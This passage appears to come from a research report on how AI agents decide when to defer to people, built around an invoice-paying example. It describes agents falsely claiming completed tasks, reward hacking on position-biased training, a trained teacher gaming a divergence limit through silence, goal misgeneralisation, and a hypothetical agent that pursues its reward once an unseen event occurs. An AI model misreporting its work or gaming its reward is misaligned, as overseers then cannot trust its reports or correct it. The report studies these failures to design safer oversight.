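If the right-hand side is 1,000, mentors have to account for at least the first 36 occurrences. This support threshold for events rises with the designer's pessimism and falls with the event's complexity. It is still only a count of how often the event happened, whatever the result.

### Staying close to an imitation

Instead of asking for help, an agent could stay close to what a trusted person would do. Developers of language models commonly do something like this when they train a model to earn rewards. They start from a *base policy*, a model that has learned to predict human text, and penalise the new policy for departing from it. They usually measure the departure by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes a choice than the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's choices. If the new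 policy always takes an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 units (called nats).

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this protection can fail in unprecedented situations because the base policy is only an imitation. A clerk might never pay an unverified account, but an imitation trained without examples of the clerk facing that choice has no data to rule out the payment and may give it a 1% probability. The agent can then make the payment with only a modest penalty, even though its divergence from the real clerk is infinite.

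The proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the clerk and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer version in which the clerk behaves identically until some new event occurs, then maximises the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer hypothesis has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. After the event, the agent can switch to maximising reward for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats. If the reward is a flawed measure of what people want, the result could be very bad.

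This bound doesn't depend on how much of the clerk's behaviour the imitator has observed. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet occurred, and it does so extremely slowly. An estimated baseline policy has a similar weakness, since its estimates are guesses wherever the log has no records.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, as scored by another model. They limited the total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The trained teachers often said nothing, which reliably produced an empty, neutral reply. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but once silence had become the pattern, continuing it added little. A third model,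 GPT-3.5, rated the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version.

A 10-nat limit on total divergence allows the agent to settle on behaviour that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers responds to a student with repeated silence. When conversations were longer but the total limit stayed the same, silence was about as frequent as in shorter conversations under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit, so a low average divergence per word does not prevent this behaviour.

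The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event and then pursuing its reward to a disastrous end. According to the paper, systems at the time were too weak to do that.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when its models of the clerk disagree. It considers several plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model predicts that the clerk clears an invoice 90% of the time and holds it 10%, and another predicts 60% and 40%, the imitator clears it 60% of the time, holds it 10%, and asks for help the remaining 30%. If the models disagree completely, it always asks. As long as the true clerk is among the plausible models, the imitator never makes an action more likely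 than the clerk would. Staying close to this imitator is therefore at least as strict as staying close to the clerk. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the proposal because they had no practical way to compute it.

### What a mentor costs

At €5 a question, 32,000 questions in a million invoices would cost €160,000. With ten features, the bill would be about €2.7 million, compared with €5 million for having a clerk check every invoice. These figures come from bounds without their constants, so a real agent might need far fewer questions, or more. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no knowledge, so it has to cover the whole space with questions. They suggest avoiding this by giving it an initial set of recorded decisions, which a company with a log could provide.

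Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so it doesn't count the mentor's own errors. If the mentor is a clerk whose decisions are each 99.99% safe, the clerk has a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without an unsafe one, and so does an agent with zero regret. Deferral may also make the clerk's record worse, because the agent hands over the unfamiliar cases, which a clerk is more likely to get wrong. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use an agent at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

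In the models with a mentor, the mentor always answers or acts in time. But a clerk may take a day to reply, and the agent needs something safe to do until then. Holding an invoice is usually safe. An agent that has withdrawn money from one account and not yet paid it into another may have no safe way to wait, so it should ask before it starts the transfer.

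## When does a high count mislead?

A high count misleads when the next case differs from the recorded ones in a way the description leaves out, or when the recorded outcomes are wrong. A gate then lets the agent act on a case that only seems familiar. This is worse than a low count, which would send the case to a person.

### The same command with a new effect

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's tools change without notice. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, a field called "attendees" in one version of the calendar was called "guests" in the other. An agent completed one task and then received a second of the same kind. In some runs, the researchers silently switched to the other version between the two tasks. The services accepted outdated requests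 without an error and ignored any field they didn't recognise, so the calendar could store a meeting with no attendees.

A high count can mislead when the experience it measures is outdated. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with valid experience always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, and agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 23%. Complete documentation raised the success rate to at least 88% for agents without experience, but only to 26–49% for those with outdated experience. Experienced agents had mostly stopped looking things up. The failure also became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew.

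Suppose an update to the payment system makes clearing a matching invoice go wrong every time. The log already has 1,940 good outcomes in 1,960 attempts, so the success rate stays above 95% until 83 more payments have failed.

### Forgetting old attempts

The usual remedy is to give old records less weight. A *sliding window* counts only the most recent attempts, such as the last 100. A *discounted count* keeps every attempt but multiplies its weight by a factor κ each time a new one arrives, so an attempt made k attempts ago counts as κ^k. With a window of 100 or κ = 0.99, the success rate of a full record drops from 99% to below 95% after about five failed payments instead of 83.

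The price is a limit on how much trust the agent can earn. With κ = 0.99, the discounted count can never exceed

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

A gate that puts this count into the rule of three cannot bound the failure rate much below 3%, even after a million payments without a failure. A bound of 0.1% needs a cap of about 3,000, or κ = 0.99967. Once the count reaches that cap, about 124 payments would have to fail before the success rate dropped below 95%.

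The right setting depends on how often the world changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (2017) sets κ to 1 − ¼·√(changes/decisions). By this formula, a cap of 100 suits a world that changes once in 625 decisions, and a cap of 3,000 suits one that changes once in 562,500. The formula is designed to achieve a high total reward, so it doesn't account for a single disastrous payment. Still, it suggests that a company whose software changes every few months can't justify a very long memory.

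Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyse windows and discounts for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions whose average rewards may jump at unknown times. They prove that an agent that learns as fast as possible in a stable world must do badly after such jumps. Its regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to T/log T, while the best possible rate is about √T. For a million decisions, these are about 72,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

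In their version, records age with every decision, whichever action the agent takes, so all the actions share the cap of 100. The effective count for an action that makes up 4% of decisions would level off at about 4. Ageing a record only when the agent repeats the same action avoids this, but then the records of an action that nobody has taken for two years keep their full weight. For invoices, it seems better to age records by the calendar, since software and tax rules change regardless of how often the agent acts.

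### Detecting a change

*Change detection* keeps the full count until there is evidence of a change, then restarts it from zero. Suppose 1% of payments on matching invoices normally fail, and the company raises an alarm if three or more fail in a block of 50. If the failure rate hasn't changed, 1.4% of blocks set off a false alarm, or about one every 3,600 payments. If the rate jumps to 10%, the first full block after the jump sets off the alarm 89% of the time. A rise to 3% takes about 260 payments to detect on average.

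With change detection, the count in a record has no cap, but the bound it gives on the failure rate holds only if no change has gone undetected. Changes also can't be detected until failures are discovered. If errors take a month to discover and the agent pays 20 invoices a day, it will make another 600 payments during that month.

The company can get an earlier warning by watching the tool instead of the outcomes. If the situation's description includes the tool's current definition, any edit to the definition's text creates a new situation with a count of zero. This could have caught three of the seven kinds of change that Xu and colleagues tested, including the renamed field, wherever the service listed its fields. In the other four, the meaning of a number changed but the definition stayed the same. Real interfaces have this problem too. In some interfaces to the task manager Todoist,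 the highest priority is 1, and in others it is 4.

Resetting every count after each change would discard good evidence. *PACMI* (2026), a method for managing an agent's memories, records which memories depend on which facts. When new evidence overturns a fact, it marks the dependent memories as invalid and preserves the history. A company could do the same with counts, resetting only those for actions that use the changed tool.

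### Failures that the log calls successes

All these remedies need a log that records failures as failures. In the tests with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience. A log built from such reports would show almost no change after the update.

A high count can also mislead when the log relies on the agent's own claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database in AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Among agents designed to signal completion explicitly, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. If that share held for the 600 overpriced invoices that the agent cleared, about 136 of the 180 failures would be logged as successes, and the recorded failure rate would be 7.3% instead of 30%.

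*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) uses the term *claim precision* for the share of completion claims that are true, which is about 76% in this example. A company can estimate it with a random audit. If a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen "successes" and finds no errors, then probably at most about 1% of the logged successes are false, whether the log holds 600 or 600,000.

The audit has to use different evidence from the original verdict. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that judges that assess an agent's work from its transcript tend to rely on the same confident closing message that misleads users. Automated tests can also miss failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded agent runs, mostly software that passed its tests without meeting security requirements. Xu and colleagues had better results when the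 agent read back what the service had stored, though this more than doubled the number of model calls.

Some outcomes never reach the log. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid, so a log based on complaints would miss most overpayments. If the outcome of 10% of payments is unknown, the failure rate could lie anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide, however many payments the company records.

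### Habits that become evidence

When an agent learns from a log that includes its own choices, repeating an action can make it look better supported than it is. In the invoice log, clerks cleared 60% of overpriced invoices. Suppose the agent always takes the most common action and the company adds its choices to the same log. After 1,000 more invoices, clearing has an action share of 80%, and after 10,000 it has 96%. The entropy falls from 1.16 bits to 0.24, so a situation on which clerks disagreed now looks settled. The agent's choices add no evidence that clearing is right, and it still goes wrong 30% of the time.

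A bad success check makes this worse. The customer-service agent justified refunds by their high satisfaction scores, so each refund counted as another "success" and supported giving more refunds.

To break the loop, the company can keep the agent's decisions separate from the clerks' and add them to the success record only after someone has checked the outcomes. It can also send a random 5% of cases to clerks who don't see the agent's proposal, which would give 500 independent decisions in every 10,000 cases. An agent's habit of copying past steps can also be useful. When Xu and colleagues gave agents a history that included one checking step, the agents copied the check along with the command, and most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared as a result.

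### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong rule from a perfect record. If two rules lead to the same action in every recorded case, the record can't show which one the agent is following. The standard example is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the problem.

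Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps, and the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend.

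In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a program that only moved right got it in 55.5%. The agent had picked up most of its coins in passing. The team, whose company was promoting its own method, then used an algorithm to propose two possible goals from new levels without rewards. After a person chose the right one, further training raised the score to 71.7%. That one answer helped more than any number of additional levels with the coin at the end would have.

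The relevant count here is the number of cases in which the two rules disagree, which was zero in the original training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

An agent can need more than 2% of its training levels to distinguish the right goal from a wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in one corner of a maze. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses reward only when the cheese is elsewhere. If that happens in a share α of levels and the maximum reward per level is 1, its average reward is at most α below the best possible,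 a gap that may be too small for training to correct. In two of their three environments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough.

The proposed remedy is to train more on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be the levels that separate the goals. In the corner maze, this worked when only 1% of levels separated them. The strongest version worked in all three environments with as few as one such level in 100,000, but it needed to know the exact best score for each level. A company with only a log of invoices would have to guess which cases to look for.

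Language models can make the same mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes models trained on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A. When the options were then shuffled, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. Some models worked out the correct number but still chose A. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this, but Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, so size alone doesn't predict which models are safe.

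Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models on shuffled options. Some recovered, while others continued to favour A, especially on questions from other subjects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar persistence in 108 maze agents, most of which learned to seek one coloured shape and then another. In 276 unfamiliar environments, the agents' preferences were consistent enough for a simple scoring model to predict the favourite in about 90% of the pairs it hadn't seen. But those preferences reflected features of the first goal, even when the second stage of training had not rewarded those features. An agent may therefore keep an old goal despite good recent experience.

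Suppose every matching invoice in the invoice agent's log arrived through the supplier portal. The agent may have learned to pay when the amounts agree, or to pay whatever comes through the portal. All 1,960 clearances fit both rules. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that doesn't distinguish between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. The company can test which rule the agent learned by sending it mismatched invoices through the portal and matching ones by email.

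### Losses too rare to appear

Suppose one payment in 10,000 triggers a fault that costs the company €2 million. The average loss is then €200 per payment, 40 times the cost of a clerk's check. Yet a log of 1,960 payments has an 82% chance of containing no such loss, and without one, acting alone looks cheap. The rule for setting a threshold from the stakes would require 1.2 million payments without this fault before the company let the agent act alone. The company would also have to know that a €2 million loss was possible, but the largest loss in a log may be far smaller than the largest that could occur.

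The log of a surviving company contains no disasters that end a business. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models manage a simulated company's finances for 132 months, ending a run early if the cash ran out. Only 16% of runs reached the end. If the risk of bankruptcy had been the same in every run and every month, it would have been about 1.4% a month, and 85% of runs would have survived the first year. A clean first year would therefore have been normal even for agents that usually went bankrupt later.

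Because the evidence is so hard to collect, limiting the loss is usually more practical. If the bank caps what the agent can pay out without a clerk at €10,000 a day, the fault can cost at most €10,000 before somebody can intervene. The number of clean payments required then falls from 1.2 million to 6,000.

### Counting only verified outcomes

Anyone who can write to an agent's record can make an action look more familiar or more successful than it is. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that persistent memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. The defence is to count an attempt as a success only when a trusted source outside the agent confirms the outcome, in a record the agent can read but not write to. For an invoice, the bank could confirm that the money left the account exactly once, and the supplier could confirm that it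 arrived, through a contact the company already knew.

If trusted sources have confirmed the outcomes of only 300 clearances, the gate should use 300 instead of 1,960. The company should choose which payments to verify before it knows how they turned out, because a record of the outcomes that are easiest to confirm would be biased towards success.

Unverified failures deserve different treatment, because ignoring a true report of failure may lead to a €5,000 mistake, while believing a false one costs a few €5 checks. So it makes sense to defer on an unverified failure until somebody has looked into it, although enough false reports could then stop the agent from working.

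### What ten thousand more records would do

Collecting more records of the same kind helps with only one of these failures, rare losses, and only if the company can survive the loss it is waiting to observe. The table shows how 10,000 more records would affect each of the examples above.

| Problem | Effect of 10,000 more records of the same kind | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has changed | If they predate the change, 504 payments must fail before the success rate drops below 95%, up from 83 | Attempts made since the change |
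| The log calls failures successes | The margin narrows from 5.5 points to 1.3, around 7.3% instead of the true 30% | Randomly chosen outcomes that somebody else has checked |
| The agent copies its own habit | The habit's share rises from 60% to 96% | Decisions by clerks who haven't seen the agent's proposal |
| Two rules fit every case | No record separates the rules | Cases in which the rules disagree |
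| A severe loss occurs once in 10,000 payments | The loss appears at least once with a probability of 63% | More of the same, up to 1.2 million |
| Somebody has tampered with the record | The new records may be false too | Outcomes confirmed by a trusted source |

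## What experience can a language-model agent count?

The most useful experience for a language-model agent to count is the checked outcomes of its own past actions, which it can store as memories or skills. The model's training text and a log of approvals can also look like experience, but the first shows how often people have written something, and the second shows how often reviewers accepted the agent's proposals. For the invoice agent, these would be how often web pages mention clearing an invoice and how often a clerk clicked "approve", neither of which shows whether the supplier received the right sum.

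### How often something occurred in the training text

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. One can treat the last few tokens as a situation and count how often they occurred.

In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of a new continuation changes with such a count. They counted the pairs of consecutive tokens in about 50 million tokens of training text, then looked for the same pairs in another 49 million. After pairs that had occurred only once in the training text, 79% of the next tokens in the second text were new, meaning they had never followed that pair in training. For pairs that had occurred F times, up to 1,000, this share fell roughly in proportion to F^−0.23. If the curve held exactly, a pair seen 1,000 times would still have a new continuation about 16% of the time.

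At that rate, halving the share of new continuations takes about 20 times as many occurrences, while halving the margin of error around a success rate takes only four times as many. The share falls slowly because language has a long tail of rare continuations. An action with only a few possible outcomes doesn't have this problem.

Contexts with the same count can also differ greatly. Among pairs that had occurred exactly four times, the share of new continuations was 25% where few of the recorded continuations had occurred only once, and 80% where most had. This supports combining a count with a measure of scatter, as Pal and Bhattacharya do with entropy. Good-Turing estimates, which use only the training text, followed the same curve but were about 12% too low for pairs, perhaps partly because neighbouring words, like invoices that arrive in batches, are not independent.

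Yu and colleagues trained a small language model on the text. After three passes, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 6% if that token had followed the pair in training, and 0.4% if it hadn't. Some of this difference arises because unusual continuations are harder to predict anyway.

Training again on the same text is no substitute for training on new text. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a lookup table for short sequences of tokens. Between the first and third passes through the text, the probability this version gave to correct but new continuations fell from about 0.06% to 0.01%. The ordinary model improved on these continuations over the same passes, so repetition isn't always harmful. But repetition didn't change the counts in the text, and the model with the table ended up more confident and less accurate than the ordinary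 one.

How often a command appears in text is weak evidence about whether it will work for an agent. A web page that mentions a command seldom records whether it worked, so a high frequency is more like a high action share than a good success record. Copies of the same tutorial raise the frequency without adding evidence. Text also describes tools as they were when it was written. If a calendar has renamed its "attendees" field to "guests", a million pages with the old name won't help the agent and may make it more likely to use the wrong one.

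Companies that sell language models rarely publish their training text, so an operator usually can't count how often something appears in it. An operator who does know that a currency code or file format is rare in the text has a reason for caution. Even when the code or format is common, the agent still needs a record of outcomes before it can act on it without supervision.

### Separate counts for a purpose and a route

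*From Interaction to Capability* (Chen, Li and Qin, 2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing, and uses counts to track how well its stored skills work. After each task, a language model reviews the recorded steps, picks out those that led to a confirmed result, and stores them as an *operation*. An operation has a purpose, such as finding the driving time between two places, and one or more routes, each a sequence of recorded steps that achieved that purpose on particular screens.

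The agent keeps separate success and failure counts for the purpose and for each route. Suppose an update moves a button, and the agent abandons the recorded taps but still finds the driving time. This counts as a success for the purpose, but the route gets no credit. For each of them, the agent calculates

r = (s + α) / (s + f + α + β)

where s is the number of successes and f the number of failures. Unclear outcomes don't count. The constants α and β are imaginary successes and failures, as in Beta smoothing. They are 2 and 1 for a purpose, and 1 and 1 for a route. The agent may reuse a purpose if its score is at least 0.55 and a route if its score is at least 0.45, provided that the required inputs are available and the route suits the current screen.

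| Record of reuse | Purpose score | Passes 0.55? | Route score | Passes 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 1 failure | 0.50 | No | 0.33 | No |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.60 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.63 | Yes | 0.57 | Yes |
| 1 success, 3 failures | 0.43 | No | 0.33 | No |

If a purpose has three successes and two failures, its score is (3 + 2)/(5 + 3), or 0.63. If its only route has one success and three failures, the route scores (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.33. In this case, the agent receives the purpose, the inputs it needs and a way to confirm the result, but has to find its own way through the app.

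A new operation passes without any record of reuse, whereas a support threshold would block it. One early failure then excludes it, perhaps for a long time, because the agent gains few new records of an operation it doesn't reuse. However, the agent resets each threshold between tasks to the midpoint between the average score of successful reuses and the average score of failed ones, with the starting value included in both averages.

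This leniency makes sense when a stored operation is only advice. The agent checks the screen after acting and accepts a result only when it sees confirmation, so a poor suggestion often wastes only a few steps. The same rule would be unsafe for payments, since a purpose with a long record could pass at the starting threshold while failing 45% of the time. It would also respond slowly to change. After 100 successes, a purpose would remain above 0.55 until its 83rd failure. Chen and colleagues leave the question of when to revise or retire old operations to future work.

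The agent attempted 117 phone tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark. Adding the stored operations raised completed tasks from 34 to 40 (29.1% to 34.2%) and cut the average number of decisions per task from 25.6 to 20.6. Tracking progress within the current task helped more, raising the success rate from 12.0% to 28.2% on its own. The six-task gain from the stored operations may be partly due to chance. The comparison also removed the entire store, so it can't show whether the counts, the smoothing or the thresholds contributed to the gain.

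The agent can also learn from failed tasks. For example, it can store the steps that saved a calendar event even if it later failed to notify the participants. In an audit of values the agent had read from apps, 93.8% of those it kept for learning were correct. Keeping only values from successful tasks would have raised this to 99.4%, but the agent would have kept 64.3% of the correct values rather than 88.3%. A company that counts steps from failed tasks would similarly get more records, but a somewhat larger share of them would be wrong.

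### When a remembered fact is safe enough to act on

Whether the agent should rely on a memory depends on what it is about to do, as well as on the memory's success rate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use the address to send routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though it knows the same things about the memory in both cases.

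Their analysis compares acting, checking first and abstaining. In the invoice example, passing the case to a clerk for €5 can replace abstaining. Suppose the bank details in the agent's memory have a 10% chance of being out of date, and an automatic check costs €1 and is right 90% of the time. The table shows the average cost of each choice, including the risk that remains after a check.

| Loss if the details are wrong | Pay without checking | Check first | Ask the clerk |
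|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €1 | €2 | €5 |
| €100 | €10 | €2.90 | €5 |
| €5,000 | €500 | €6 | €5 |

The agent should pay without checking if the possible loss is below about €21, check first if it is between €21 and €310, and go straight to the clerk if it is higher. A check is worth making only if the result could change what the agent does. The agent would pay despite a warning if the possible loss were small, and would still go to the clerk after a confirmation if it were large.

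Of all cases, 81% have correct details that the check confirms, and 1% have out-of-date details that it also confirms. After a confirmation, the chance that the details are wrong is 1/82, or about 1.2%. If a wrong payment costs €5,000, this risk costs €61 on average, so the agent should ask the clerk whatever the check shows. If a wrong payment costs more than about €410, this check would be useless even if it were free.

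More reliable checks are worth buying over a wider range of stakes. With 99.9% reliability, the upper limit rises from €310 to about €35,000, and a perfect check costing less than €4.50 would have no upper limit. Two imperfect checks can also be worth buying when one isn't. If the possible loss is €1,000, one 90% check can't change the decision. But if the agent makes a second, independent check after a confirmation and pays only if both confirm the details, the average cost is €4.17, which is less than the clerk's €5. The second check adds almost nothing if both consult the same outdated supplier list.

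Wang and colleagues turned this into a gate called AMV-Guard. A language model and a set of rules list the facts that a proposed action depends on, and a statistical model estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong. The language model's confidence score is only one input to that estimate; others include the age, source and consistency of the memory. The gate then chooses the check with the greatest expected benefit, or looks for useful pairs of checks if no single check is worth running.

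They tested the gate in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, on 640 cases, many of which included remembered facts that they had deliberately made false. The rate of harmful approvals was 67% for an agent that always proceeded and still 24% when every check was run. AMV-Guard and a fixed checking policy with the same inputs both reduced the rate to zero, but AMV-Guard's checks cost 33.9% less. The zero applies to the gate's decisions, and the paper's separate measure of raw harm was still 7.0%. In a second environment, AppWorld, a simpler version of the gate cut checking costs by 21.3%, but the agent completed slightly fewer tasks and the gate approved slightly fewer of the safe actions.

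In practice, much depends on the 10% in the example, which a company can estimate by counting. If it has reconfirmed 300 sets of stored bank details and found 30 out of date, 10% is a reasonable starting point. The estimate would be too low for a request that a fraudster has made to look routine, so the company would need a separate record of requests to change the details.

### Autonomy that an agent earns and can lose

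A company can also widen an agent's permissions as its record improves. Taneja and Weber's gate does this by counting consecutive approvals. Approvals are easy to collect because reviewers produce them as they work. But a reviewer who approves everything gives any agent a perfect record, so approvals justify autonomy only if somebody also checks how the approved actions turned out.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for agents that write software, from suggesting code while a person applies every change to merging and deploying code unattended. An agent would reach a level for one class of tasks when its record met that level's targets, and would lose it automatically if the record got worse. For the fourth level, at which agents run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work, independent checks would have to support at least 95% of the agent's claims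 to have completed a task.

The agents in the study were far from this target. In 45 recorded sessions by one developer, agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and only 42% of those items had any independent check between the edit and being marked complete. About 23% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit. These figures may not hold for other developers or tools.

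Before a company could rely on the targets, they would also need to account for whether checks passed and set a minimum number of tasks. Khan and K S point out that their prototype detects whether a check ran, but not whether it passed, so an agent could reach 95% with tests that kept failing. A minimum is needed because an agent with checks behind 19 of 20 completed tasks meets the 95% target, but its true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The proposal remains untested as a way to grant or withdraw permissions, because the prototype only observes agents and nobody has yet built the part that would enforce the levels.

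*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that is collecting evidence for a similar decision. Its agents write and repair scientific computing jobs on shared machines. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it always needs approval before it submits a job. In one case, an agent was rebuilding software that reconstructs images of a black hole. After two failed runs, it found that some packages were missing and rebuilt them with the user's approval. The third run completed all 55 jobs.

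For each failed run, the system records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether the user reran the job and how the new run ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. Thareja and colleagues intend to use these records to decide whether an agent may, for example, resubmit a repaired job on its own. When they wrote the paper, they had not yet collected any feedback for evaluation, and no type of action had moved to the level at which agents act without confirmation. The permission controls work in practice, but relaxing them based on evidence is untested here too.

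The records will still have limits as more are collected. They begin with failures, so they can show how well an agent repairs a broken job, but not how often it would submit a bad one. A user may also report that a suggestion worked because the job finished, without checking whether the scientific result was right.

### Replacing the underlying model

When a company replaces the language model inside its agent, frequencies from the old model's training text are no longer relevant, because the new model learned from different text. The files of memories and approvals remain, but they record what happened when the agent used the old model.

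Some of this information, such as the fact that a supplier changed banks in March, remains useful whichever model reads the memory. A success rate, however, depends partly on the model that produced it. In Chen and colleagues' system, a route's record depends heavily on whether the app still has the same screens, but a purpose's record also reflects how well the model improvised when a route failed. The purpose counts are therefore probably less reliable after a change of model. The experiments didn't test this, because each benchmark used a single model and started with an empty store.

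The most cautious approach is to include the model's version in the situation's description, which resets every count to zero after an upgrade. But at 20 invoices a day, an agent needs 150 days to collect 3,000 clean attempts. If the company changed models every six months, the agent would act alone for only about one month in every six.

The company could instead keep the old record at a reduced weight. Suppose the old model had 300 clean attempts and each now counts as a tenth of an attempt. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate rises from 0.33% to 3.1%, and it falls again as the new model adds clean attempts of its own. A tenth is a guess about how similarly the two models behave, and the company should base the weight on a test.

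Khan and K S suggest such a test, which is to give the old and new models identical tasks and compare the results. A company could use stored invoices whose correct treatment it has already verified. Replaying 3,000 of them might take hours instead of months, and would show where the new model does worse. But a replay can't show the consequences of a decision that nobody made at the time. If the new model asks for a corrected invoice where the old one paid, the log doesn't contain a reply from the supplier, so the company can learn how that request turns out only from new cases.

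## Do other uncertainty signals tell an agent better when to defer?

Other uncertainty signals can identify doubtful decisions that a count of past experience misses, but many miss unfamiliar cases that a count would catch. Most measure a model's confidence in its answer, which can be high even for something the model has hardly ever seen. None of the experiments described below compares its signal with a count, so they can't show which would prevent more mistakes for the same number of deferrals.

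### Entropy on a familiar and an unfamiliar invoice

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. An agent can turn these probabilities into an uncertainty score at no extra cost, provided that the company running the model discloses them. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, use two such scores for an action that is L tokens long:

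perplexity score = −(1/L) · sum of ln p(yᵢ)

mean token entropy = (1/L) · sum of Hᵢ

Here p(yᵢ) is the probability of the token the model wrote, and Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over all the tokens it could have written at that point. Both scores are zero if the model was certain of every token. They measure the model's uncertainty about which token to write, whereas the entropy in Pal and Bhattacharya's procurement gate measures how much past choices in the log varied.

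Suppose the invoice agent's model has learned to predict what clerks do. The table shows its probabilities for two invoices.

| Invoice | Recorded cases | Clear | Hold | Ask for a correction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly above the order | 1,000 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 1.16 bits |
| Supplier's first in a foreign currency, amounts agree | 3 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.08 bits |

A gate that defers when entropy is above 1 bit sends the overpriced invoice to a clerk and lets the agent pay the foreign one. A count gate with a threshold of 50 does the opposite. Entropy is high for the overpriced invoice because clerks treat such invoices differently, and more records wouldn't change that. Entropy is low for the foreign invoice because the model applies a rule it learned elsewhere, that clerks pay when the amounts agree. The probabilities don't show whether that rule holds for foreign currencies.

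The same thing can happen after a distribution shift. If a calendar renames its "attendees" field, a model that learned the old name may keep using it just as confidently. Entropy rises only if the change alters the model's input in a way that makes its predictions less certain.

### Disagreement and distance

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Their disagreement is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If five models all give the probabilities in the table for the overpriced invoice, both terms are 1.16 bits and the disagreement is zero. If three are 99% sure the clerk would clear the foreign invoice and two are 99% sure the clerk would hold it, the disagreement is about 0.89 bits. Disagreement is therefore high where the models lack data and low where the outcome itself varies, as a measure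 of epistemic uncertainty should be.

Disagreement between models signals uncertainty only if the models make different predictions about cases the data doesn't cover. Five models trained on the same log may all learn to pay whenever the amounts match, in which case they won't disagree about the foreign invoice. They may also keep agreeing after a tool changes, for the same reason that a single model stays confident.

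Sampling one model several times is easier than training five models, but it can't replace them. Ten samples for the overpriced invoice would typically include about six that clear it and four that don't. For the foreign invoice, there is a 90% chance that all ten would clear it. Sampling therefore makes the same mistake as entropy and takes ten times as much computation. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated sampling as infeasible for agents on long tasks because the extra computation recurs at every turn.

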